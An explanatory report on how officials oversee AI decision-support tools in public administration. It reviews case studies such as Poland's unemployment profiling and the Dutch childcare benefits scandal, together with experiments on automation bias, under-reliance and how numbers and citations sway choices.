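# Human oversight of AI decision-support tools in public administration: expert judgement, auditable outputs and over-reliance

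## What are these tools, and what is human oversight of them meant to do?

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help officials decide what support an unemployed person gets, which immigration case to take up first, or which policy options to put before a minister. Many of these uses involve AI decision-support tools, which give an official a summary, score, ranking or recommendation but leave the decision to the official. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct, override or stop such a tool. In practice, it often consists of one person reading an output before acting on it. That person may be a caseworker, a police officer, a policy analyst or a domain expert, meaning someone whose expertise is in the policy field rather than in AI.

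Governments rely a good deal on human oversight of these tools. Some laws require it for high-stakes uses, and agencies cite it when critics ask who is accountable for a result.

### When advice becomes the decision

An automated decision takes effect without anyone's approval, as when software compares two income records and sends a debt notice. Advice from a decision-support tool takes effect only when an official adopts it. In practice, this difference depends on whether the official has the time, information and permission to disagree.

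Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes how the software gave each of 24 items of data about a person between 0 and 8 points and used the total to assign the profile. The designers meant the profile as advice, and a clerk made the final decision. Some clerks treated it as one part of a wider diagnosis, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted, but many others treated the computer's choice as final.

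The reasons were excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in that position can do little except accept the profile. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement, and recommends that where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the agency treat the tool as if it were operating on its own.

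A dispute in the United Kingdom concerns the same point. The Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to prioritise immigration cases and recommend action on them. In a statement reproduced by the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the department said that IPIC "provides recommendations only", that staff may reject any of them, and that it sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. The campaign group Privacy International, which obtained internal documents, objects that officials must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Both accounts can be true, because officials keep the formal power to refuse, while the design makes agreeing less work for anyone with a full caseload.

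The EDPS therefore considers oversight effective only when human involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer. Drawing on earlier academic work, it sets four conditions: the overseer needs a means of intervening, access to the information required to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as caring more about a fair result than about processing cases quickly. Poland's advisers could intervene, but they had little of the information they needed and little real freedom to override the output. The EDPS also warns agencies against using the human check to justify deploying a weak tool, since the errors of a flawed system are often subtle enough for well-trained staff to miss.

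The second purpose of oversight is to keep somebody answerable. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, a short guide for policymakers, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) ask that a specific named person answer for each decision to which a model contributed. An agency can easily meet this requirement without achieving the first purpose, by naming a person who had no realistic way of checking the output. That person is then blamed for errors that nobody could have caught.

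### Scores, document assistants and table-fillers

The information a tool displays determines what an official can check. Predictive scores are the oldest of these tools. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers used the category when deciding whether to charge someone or send them to a rehabilitation programme. A score reduces many facts to one value, so an officer who disagrees with a "high" rating has to work out which facts produced it.

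Policy officials more often encounter assistants that retrieve and synthesise documents. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes several that the British government built for itself. Consult groups responses to public consultations, according to the government a thousand times faster than human analysts. Parlex helps the teams behind a bill plan its passage through parliament. Redbox summarised submissions and other policy papers, and had more than 1,000 users in two departments when the paper appeared. It used retrieval-augmented generation: officials uploaded their own documents, the software found passages relevant to a question, and a language model used those passages to write an answer. An official can check such an answer against the passages if the tool shows which ones it used.

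The same language models can also produce structured output, meaning output in fixed fields rather than free prose. For example, an analyst might supply a template with one row for each policy option and columns for cost, strength of evidence and legal risk, and have the model fill in the cells or rank the options from best to worst. Unless the developers have attached a separate calculation, the model generates a score such as "7 out of 10" by the same process it uses to write sentences, even though the output looks much like the product of a scoring formula.

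### How a language model produces text

Most current policy-analysis tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. As Fourie and colleagues explain, the software first splits the input into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The model uses all these lists to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then selects one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. Because the selection is random, the same question can produce different answers.

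To continue the half-written sentence "The pilot scheme cut reoffending by", an LLM assigns probabilities to "10", "a third" and thousands of other continuations, based on what tends to follow such words in its training text and in any documents the user has supplied. If those documents include the evaluation of the scheme, the right figure will probably get most of the weight. If they don't, the model may still produce a figure, in a sentence that reads just as well. Developers can train a model towards abstention, which is refusing to answer when the evidence is insufficient, but the basic procedure has no step that checks whether the sentence is true. Fourie and colleagues liken an LLM to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation instead of the correct number, and they count wholly fabricated sources and figures among its errors. The Institute for Government notes that wrong answers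 often sound plausible, so officials need domain knowledge to spot them.

### Where the tools enter policy work

Political scientists have described policymaking as a sequence of stages, a series of small adjustments, and a contest between coalitions. Fourie and colleagues treat it as information processing and divide it into four functions, each of which an LLM can support.

Collection is gathering relevant, representative and reliable information. A model can go through more parliamentary debates, existing policies and citizens' submissions than a team could read. Interpretation is working out what the material means, and a model can produce comparisons and analyses for people to review. Synthesis is bringing the material together in a balanced way. A model can offer a first consolidated view for experts to question, or officials can use it to check their own reading of the evidence for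 bias. Drafting is writing the policy itself. Fourie and colleagues think LLMs are perhaps most capable at this stage, producing fluent first drafts and versions for different audiences.

An official who checks only the finished draft can spot a clumsy or false sentence much more easily than a failure of collection, such as a report that the tool never found, because nothing in the draft shows what is missing. Fourie and colleagues note that the training data of many commercial models comes mostly from a small number of languages and countries, so the gaps are unlikely to be random. Failures of synthesis can also be hard to see. The Institute for Government worries that a draft can implicitly rank one political principle above another, leaving the minister with a recommendation that doesn't show the trade-off.

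### How many public servants use them

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. It found that 74% had used some form of AI at work and 68% had used generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that create text or images. In the United Kingdom, the share using generative AI had risen to 55%, from 22% in the team's 2023 survey. Use has probably grown since March 2025.

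| Region | Respondents | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 999 | 55% | 36% |
| EU (seven countries) | 568 | 65% | 19% |
| United States | 950 | 70% | 32% |
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | just over 50% |

Individual use exceeds adoption by employers everywhere, and the gap is widest in the EU, at 65% against 19%. Esnaashari and colleagues interpret this as bottom-up adoption, in which workers pick up consumer tools without waiting for procurement. This makes oversight difficult, because an agency can hardly design checks for a tool it has not acquired and may not know its staff are using. More than half of respondents found the existing guidance insufficient, and only 8% of those in the UK had heard of the government's framework for generative AI more than a year after its publication.

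The percentages need some caution. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, ran the questionnaire only in English and applied no weighting. They say that the sample does not represent the public workforce and may favour people at ease with technology. Teachers and health workers made up about half of the sample. Only 9% of the EU respondents, or roughly fifty people, worked in legislation and governance, the category closest to policy analysis. Of these, 57% used AI and 16% said their organisation had adopted it. The adoption figures also rely on workers' beliefs about what their employer has done, which may be wrong.

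The survey also doesn't give a reliable count of people using decision-support tools. Between 25% and 32% of respondents in the UK, the EU and the US said they had used decision-support AI, as did 62% in South Africa. But the survey defined it in medical terms, as identifying conditions or predicting risk, so a housing officer with a scoring tool might well have answered no. Generative AI users mostly reported office work. More than 70% used it to write emails, and over half used it to review documents or to write and review reports. An AI summary that shapes a briefing is also decision support, even if the official who asked for it wouldn't call it that.

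### Two ways to be wrong

Each time an official considers an output, the tool is right or wrong, and the official accepts or rejects what it produced.

| | Official accepts the output | Official rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Tool is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Both reduce accuracy, though public debate dwells on over-reliance. If a tool gets 90 cases in 100 right, an official who accepts every output makes 90 correct decisions. A more sceptical colleague who corrects 6 of the 10 errors but also changes 9 of the 90 right answers to wrong ones makes 87. The colleague's catch rate, the share of the tool's wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, is 60%. The wrongful override rate,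 the share of the tool's correct outputs that a reviewer changes to something wrong, is 10%.

In general, if the tool's accuracy is *a*, the catch rate *c* and the wrongful override rate *w*, accuracy after review is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Review improves on the bare tool only when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. For a tool that is 90% accurate and a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors, *w* has to stay below about 6.7%. If the tool improves to 98%, the limit drops to about 1.2%. The better the tool, the more selective its reviewer has to be. (The sum treats all errors as equally bad, which a person wrongly refused a benefit would dispute.)

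To be selective, an official needs some sign of which outputs to doubt. Provenance, the recorded link from a claim to the source passage, data or calculation behind it, lets the official look for such a sign. A stated confidence level helps if the tool is well calibrated, meaning that claims given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. An audit trail is a stored record that lets a third party reconstruct how an output was produced, checked and used, and so find errors later.

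Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. It is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Selective adherence is the related tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or existing belief. Both are psychological, but the Polish case suggests that over-reliance has other causes too. An adviser who doubts a profile but accepts it because the manager forbids changes has relied on a wrong output without being biased towards it. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, criticises earlier research for concentrating on cognitive limits. Her study of the Polish algorithm traces the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An agency that attributes every wrongly accepted output to automation bias will train its staff when it should reduce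 their caseloads.

### An older problem from cockpits and control rooms

Engineers and psychologists encountered these difficulties decades before governments did. Early work on automation bias was mostly about pilots, and the classic paper on the wider problem, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), is about industrial process plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

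Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to monitor an automated plant or to take over when it goes wrong. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice when the plant goes wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. And if the plant's owners installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot verify each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that the monitor has "an impossible task". Requiring operators to keep a log was a standard way to hold their attention, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

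Unlike control-room operators, policy analysts have time to open the source document, and they can verify a summary if its provenance is good. Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly to a predictive score, which may combine more variables than anyone can weigh by hand. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

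Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The Institute for Government expects the same problem in the civil service. Junior officials have traditionally built their expertise by gathering and synthesising evidence, which LLMs now do quickly, and they will need that expertise to recognise when a model has got something wrong.

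## Do officials and caseworkers over-trust the tool's answers?

To measure whether people recognise a tool's mistakes, four research teams gave officials or people in similar jobs advice from a tool and recorded what they did with it. Some participants followed wrong advice on questions they could probably have answered correctly alone. But participants also ignored a lot of good advice, and in two of the experiments they would have done better by accepting all of the tool's advice.

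### Does an algorithm's score carry more weight than an expert's?

Laboratory studies in aviation and healthcare had repeatedly found automation bias before anyone looked for it in government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for it there in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Earlier experiments on risk scores in American courts had compared people who saw a score with people who saw none. That comparison can't show whether it matters that a machine produced the score, since people might also defer to a score from a human expert.

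Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, all built around one task. Participants acted as members of a high-school board that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told a random half of participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The two kinds of evidence always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who dismissed that teacher had followed the score over the personnel officer's evaluation.

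Few people followed the score, whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants. Among 605 Dutch citizens in February 2020, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants' identical one. Citizens were reasonable participants because lay people sit on Dutch school boards. In a repeat with 904 citizens the next month, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. The two samples together were large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

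The third experiment, in February 2021, tested 1,345 civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies. They followed the algorithm less often than the human consultants (4.8% against 8.6%), the opposite of automation bias. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was small and not statistically significant (6.9% against 8.8%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc infer that recent news had made the others wary of algorithms.

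The design has no right answer, so it can't show whether participants judged well. If the scores really had been 95% accurate, about nine in ten participants would have under-relied on them by choosing a few lines of prose over better evidence.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The news concerned the Dutch Tax Authority. In 2018, it became known that the authority had for years wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefits and demanded the money back (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Families fell into serious financial trouble, and some parents lost custody of their children.

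A learning algorithm that used nationality as a criterion had helped choose which applications to investigate. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, tax staff then checked the flagged applications by hand, sometimes after asking the applicant for more information. This made the algorithm a decision-support tool with a human check, but the check did not protect the families. The Dutch data protection authority judged both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations discriminatory. It later fined the tax service because, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021), inspectors should not have kept records of second nationality or used them in deciding whom to investigate. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, a few weeks before the civil servants received their survey.

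The state has compensated 44,000 people, but at least 20,000 of them were never victims, according to a report by the newspaper NRC cited in NL Times. In December 2026, three members of parliament questioned the government about a new court ruling that holds the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

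The scandal had serious effects, but it is weak evidence of automation bias, because officials whose own investigations discriminated might have targeted the same families without an algorithm.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence is a better description of what may have happened in the tax offices. It means that officials accept a "high risk" flag more readily when it concerns someone they already suspect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in their second experiment by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. About half of the participants saw the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people with a Moroccan background, and the rest saw a typical Dutch surname. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against El Amrani, and 8.6% when it counted against the teacher with the Dutch name.

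This result is less firm than its frequent citation suggests. It is significant at the usual threshold on a one-sided test (p = 0.04) but not on a two-sided one (p = 0.08), and it lost significance when the researchers removed people who had not read the task properly. Most of the raw difference also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, 12.9% followed the score against El Amrani and 6.2% against the Dutch-named teacher. When the score came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The sample is too small to establish that the two groups differ, but these figures do not support Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's expectation that a machine's apparent neutrality would make people feel freer to discriminate.

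Courts offer some evidence from real decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pretrial hearings in 2011. Judges there were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

The Dutch civil servants did not show this pattern. They were less likely to follow the score against El Amrani (5.0%) than against the teacher with the Dutch name (8.3%). Professional training might explain this, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it, because other research finds discrimination among highly trained officials too. The participants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly on a survey panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc prefer a third explanation, that the scandal had made officials alert to this kind of error. A third of the participants mentioned the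 scandal unprompted when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. If they are right, officials may become less alert as they forget the scandal, but nobody has repeated the survey to test this.

### When overseers know that the tool discriminates

A harder test of oversight is whether people correct for a discriminatory tool after being told what is wrong with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran this test for the European Commission with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

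To get applicants whose real performance they knew, the researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and then play a game in which each received money and decided how much to return to the lender. They used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

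Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either as an employer hiring someone to do the sums or as a lender hoping for repayment, and earned more if the person they picked performed well. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had the fair tool and 477 had the generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The team warned users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

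Despite the warning, professionals followed the discriminatory tool just as often as the fair one, though they followed neither very often. Even when the tool graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and no automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either tool every time, but those with a tool earned no more than those without.

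This weak influence still changed who got the jobs and loans. Without a tool, the professionals slightly favoured women. The fair tool removed that preference, while the generic tool led them to discriminate against both women and Italians. The generic tool's bias was always in the same direction, so small shifts in individual choices added up to a difference between groups. This may be the study's most important finding for a public body, because a manager who saw staff overriding the tool nearly half the time would probably assume that oversight was working.

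Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' stated preferences for one gender or nationality affected their choices by about the same amount with the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool. They also write that people followed the generic tool more when it matched their own preferences, which would be selective adherence, but this claims more than their measurements support.

In later interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and asked for better guidance on when to override the tool. The Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

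### Wrong answers to easy questions

The tools in the Dutch and Commission experiments predicted how well a person would perform, but many officials now use chatbots that answer questions about rules. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how such a chatbot's accuracy affects its users' accuracy. The participants were 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, with four years' experience on average. They help people apply for food benefits under the American SNAP programme but don't decide claims, and they advise on so many other programmes that few can become expert in any one.

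Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about hypothetical clients. One question was whether a client of a certain age and disability status could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the questions on errors that auditors often find in real cases, and had two specialists confirm every answer. A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. Language models wrote the suggestions, but the researchers chose in advance which questions would come with a wrong one, so that each caseworker's chatbot was right between 53% and 100% of the time. They asked everyone not to look anything up.

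The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, where guessing would have given 20–25%. Even a chatbot that was only 53–73% accurate helped on average, with caseworkers scoring 57%. They scored 73% with a chatbot that was 80–93% accurate and 76% with one that was at least 96% accurate.

The harm occurred on the questions the chatbot got wrong. For 35 questions, the researchers had both a correct and a plausible wrong suggestion, so they could compare all three situations.

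| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

When the chatbot gave caseworkers a wrong suggestion on easy questions, their accuracy fell from 75% to 30%. Most of those who would have known the right answer apparently abandoned it when the chatbot suggested a wrong one. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that they lacked the confidence to override the chatbot.

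The same figures show how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by about 45, so the chatbot has to be right more than about 81% of the time. On hard questions it only has to be right about 17% of the time, because caseworkers answered so few of them correctly on their own that wrong suggestions could do little harm. This assumes that people treat a suggestion the same way however accurate the chatbot is overall, which fits what the researchers observed. The chatbot that some of these organisations had piloted scored 85% on the test questions, so it would help a great deal with hard questions but hardly at all with easy ones.

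The figure for easy questions is uncertain because there were only four of them. The researchers also sorted questions by how well the control group had done, so some questions probably counted as easy because of lucky guesses. They also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions available. The drop on medium questions, from 54% to 22%, is in the same direction and is based on more questions.

### The AI underreliance plateau

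Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, and then began to lag behind. Caseworkers given a chatbot in the top accuracy range could have scored at least 96% by copying its answers, but they averaged 76%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that people consistently perform worse than the AI helping them. The gap was widest on hard questions. Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers got only 65% of those right, compared with 22% on their own.

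On the 35 questions in the table, the catch rate was about 19% and the wrongful override rate about 27%. At those rates, having a caseworker review the chatbot's answers improves on the chatbot alone only if the chatbot is right less than about 41% of the time, and no agency would knowingly buy a tool that inaccurate. As a filter for the chatbot's errors, the caseworkers made the answers worse. But a multiple-choice test leaves out most of their job, including finding out a client's circumstances, so this result doesn't measure their overall usefulness.

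The gap between caseworker and chatbot is large and clear, but the flattening of the curve is less certain. Only 17 caseworkers had a chatbot in the middle range, and their score differs from the top group's by about three points, which is roughly the standard error of either estimate.

Caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was almost zero (0.04). They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time whatever its quality, and their years of experience had little to do with their scores. The same people therefore both over-relied and under-relied on the chatbot in the same test. Telling them to trust it less would have reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

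Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau to lack of trust, but carelessness may explain some of it. Caseworkers got 15% of the easy questions wrong even with a correct suggestion on the screen. In a check on whether participants were reading the instructions, 37% failed, although their scores were not significantly lower than other participants'. The chatbot barely changed the median time per question, which was 37 seconds with it and 38 without.

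### Editing drafts in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found much less to worry about among adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment-insurance claims. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both. The researchers worked with Colorado's labour department to build a tool that suggests topics to ask about and then drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to.

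Eight adjudicators used the tool on old claims from people who had quit their jobs. They alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and produced 788 drafts in all. Six reviewers from the department's quality-assurance team and senior management compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing whether a person, the tool or both had written them.

The adjudicators used the tool's draft unedited 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely 1% of the time. Otherwise they revised it, and the reviewers strongly preferred the revised drafts to the tool's originals. Magesh and colleagues conclude that there was little evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance.

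They also found little evidence that the tool helped. Reviewers had no significant preference between drafts that adjudicators wrote with the tool and drafts they wrote without it. Average drafting time fell by four seconds, which could easily be chance. The tool made the questionnaires slightly longer, with an average of 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, which leaves claimants and employers with more to answer.

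The tool had no measurable overall advantage, but all eight adjudicators called it useful. Six said they would use it regularly, and five rated its draft questions very good or excellent, though only half thought it saved time. If the department had relied on a satisfaction survey, it would have adopted the tool.

Comparing the tool with past work would have misled the department in the same way. In 54% of comparisons, the reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the department had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred what the eight adjudicators wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been better than average. They also had no backlog, and they knew that someone was studying their work, which tends to make people more careful (the Hawthorne effect).

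The one sign of a real gain came from two adjudicators, who reported that the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. The reviewers clearly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Without the tool, their work had compared poorly with their colleagues'. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such tools may help less experienced staff most, by making decisions more consistent. Because this rests on only two people, it is a hypothesis for the next trial to test.

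The finding of no over-reliance is also tentative. Some drafts presumably needed no changes, so the 22% is not an error rate. The researchers planted no faulty drafts, so the trial can't measure how often adjudicators catch them. Editing also doesn't prove that an adjudicator checked the substance, because they can tidy the wording of five questions without noticing that a sixth is missing.

### Why the results differ

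| Experiment | What people could check the advice against | Known right answer? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | A conflicting evaluation on the same screen | No | About 5–12% followed the score |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | The applicant details that the tool used | Yes, the applicant's performance | Mostly ignored the tool, fair or not |
| Gosciak and colleagues | Their own memory | Yes, confirmed by specialists | Followed many wrong answers and rejected many right ones |
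| Magesh and colleagues | The claim details | No, reviewers compared drafts | Edited most drafts |

Whether people could check the tool's answers independently probably explains much of how they responded to them. The Dutch participants had a second opinion beside the score and could see that the two conflicted. The Colorado adjudicators could compare every suggested question with the claim. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memories, and only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. Without a way to check, people have little to go on except a general inclination to agree or disagree, which the steady 70% agreement rate in Los Angeles seems to reflect.

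Task difficulty also matters. The SNAP questions covered rules that trip up specialist staff, while adjudicators write follow-up questions every week. A person who already knows what a good answer looks like can improve a draft quickly. But the results on easy SNAP questions suggest that people sometimes abandon an answer even when they know it.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experimenters measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. An agreement rate can't show whether they do. Suppose a tool is right in 70 cases out of 100 and an official accepts 70 of its outputs. The official may have accepted all the correct ones, or may have accepted outputs at random, which on average means 49 correct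 ones and 21 wrong ones. The Dutch experiments recorded only agreement. Gosciak and colleagues recorded errors against an answer key, and are the only one of the four teams to show directly how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, but the department had chosen the participants and there were only eight of them, despite the hundreds of drafts in the study. If one official in ten tends to over-rely on the tool, such a group could easily include none of them. The Dutch and Commission studies are far larger, so their finding that people don't automatically defer to a score is more secure.

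This evidence may also be out of date. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They point out that many of their participants knew little about public-sector algorithms, or knew them chiefly from the childcare scandal, and they expect deference to grow as officials get used to systems that usually work. Automation bias appeared most clearly in aviation and healthcare, where people had worked with reliable automation for years. A large share of public servants now use tools like ChatGPT at work, and a bad experience with a risk score in 2021 may not make them suspicious of a chatbot that has recently been reliable.

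None of the four experiments reproduced the pressure of a real caseload, and that pressure contributed to over-reliance in Poland's job centres. One adjudicator in Colorado thought the tool would be most useful during a backlog, but that is also when adjudicators would have the least time to edit its drafts, which needed editing before they were good enough to send. Over-reliance is therefore probably greater in a busy office than it was in the experiments.

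### From casework to policy analysis

None of these teams studied policy analysts. The OECD lists automation bias and selective adherence as errors civil servants may make if they use AI to research and design policy, but presents this as a question for future research.

The numbers from casework can't simply be applied to policy analysis, because measuring how often people catch wrong answers requires knowing which answers are correct. California's rules settle whether a client may deduct a bus fare, but two competent analysts may rank the options differently when asked whether a government should subsidise bus fares. Researchers could still measure whether an analyst notices a false figure or an invented source in a briefing. They can't score the recommendation as right or wrong in the same way, so nobody can use the SNAP results to work out how often an analyst would wrongly override one.

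The outputs also differ. Participants in these experiments saw a score, a short answer or a handful of draft questions, while a policy summary may contain dozens of claims, and its worst fault may be an omission. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary had "called out something completely different". The interviewee who described this said that the client might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. This is a second-hand account of one case, but policy staff give language models the same kind of task. An analyst who asks for a summary of 200 consultation responses has usually not read them, so is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

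Selective adherence may also affect how analysts read the tool's summaries, though in a different form. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc took the idea from research showing that decision-makers give more weight to information that fits their existing beliefs and contest information that doesn't. An analyst who already favoured a policy would very likely check a supportive summary less strictly than a hostile one. But the Dutch experiment changed a teacher's surname, so it can't show how strongly people favour advice that agrees with their politics, their department's position or what they think the minister wants to hear.

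Finally, participants in these experiments made the decision or wrote the draft alone, but a policy briefing normally passes through several people before it reaches a minister. Later readers might catch what the first one missed, or each might assume that someone earlier had opened the sources.

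## Do tables, scores and citations make an output seem more reliable than it is?

A policy analyst can ask a language model to compare options in prose or in a table with scores and citations. The table looks more rigorous, even if the model produced both in the same way. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment comparing how well policy analysts check the two versions. They have tested the parts of a structured output separately, mostly on members of the public, so any lesson for analysts is an inference from other settings.

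The evidence is mixed. Numbers and citations can sway people for poor reasons. But links to real, relevant sources help people reject wrong answers, and short extracts from a source let them check a table quickly.

### Numbers shift choices

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 preregistered experiments (with analysis plans fixed in advance) with more than 23,000 participants. In a typical experiment, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers showed one attribute, chosen at random, as a number and the other in words, icons or a bar graph. People chose an option more often when the attribute it was better on was shown as a number. Chang and colleagues call this "quantification fixation".

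In one experiment, about 2,000 people imagined voting on which of two parks their city should fund. One had a higher expected benefit to the community, and the other was more efficient. When benefit was shown as a score out of 100 and efficiency as a bar graph, 84.1% chose the high-benefit park. When efficiency was shown as a number instead, 75.0% did. The effect persisted in a similar experiment in which the researchers added tick marks to the bars and made people wait ten seconds.

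Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to comparison fluency, the ease with which people can judge the difference between two values. It is easy to see how far 75 is from 25, but comparing two bars or two adjectives takes an extra step. To test this, they gave some of the park voters awkward fractions, 51/68 and 23/92, which equal 75% and 25%. The advantage of the numbered attribute disappeared. The high-benefit park was chosen by 72.7% of voters when benefit was given in numbers and by 78.4% when efficiency was.

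The effect was stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers, but actual numerical skill made no detectable difference. This is a concern for policy units, which tend to recruit such people, although the experiment's participants were ordinary Americans choosing a charity.

Some obvious remedies don't work. In a choice between conference venues, participants had a key showing that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3, but whether ratings appeared as words or numbers still moved choices by 17 percentage points. The effect also persisted when participants saw a range instead of a single figure, and when their pay depended on picking a good worker. In the worker experiment, they earned 6% less if the numbers described the less informative of two tests.

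Using the same format for both attributes did work in a choice between two engineers for promotion, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay.

| What appeared as a number | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 32.7% |
| Both attributes | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

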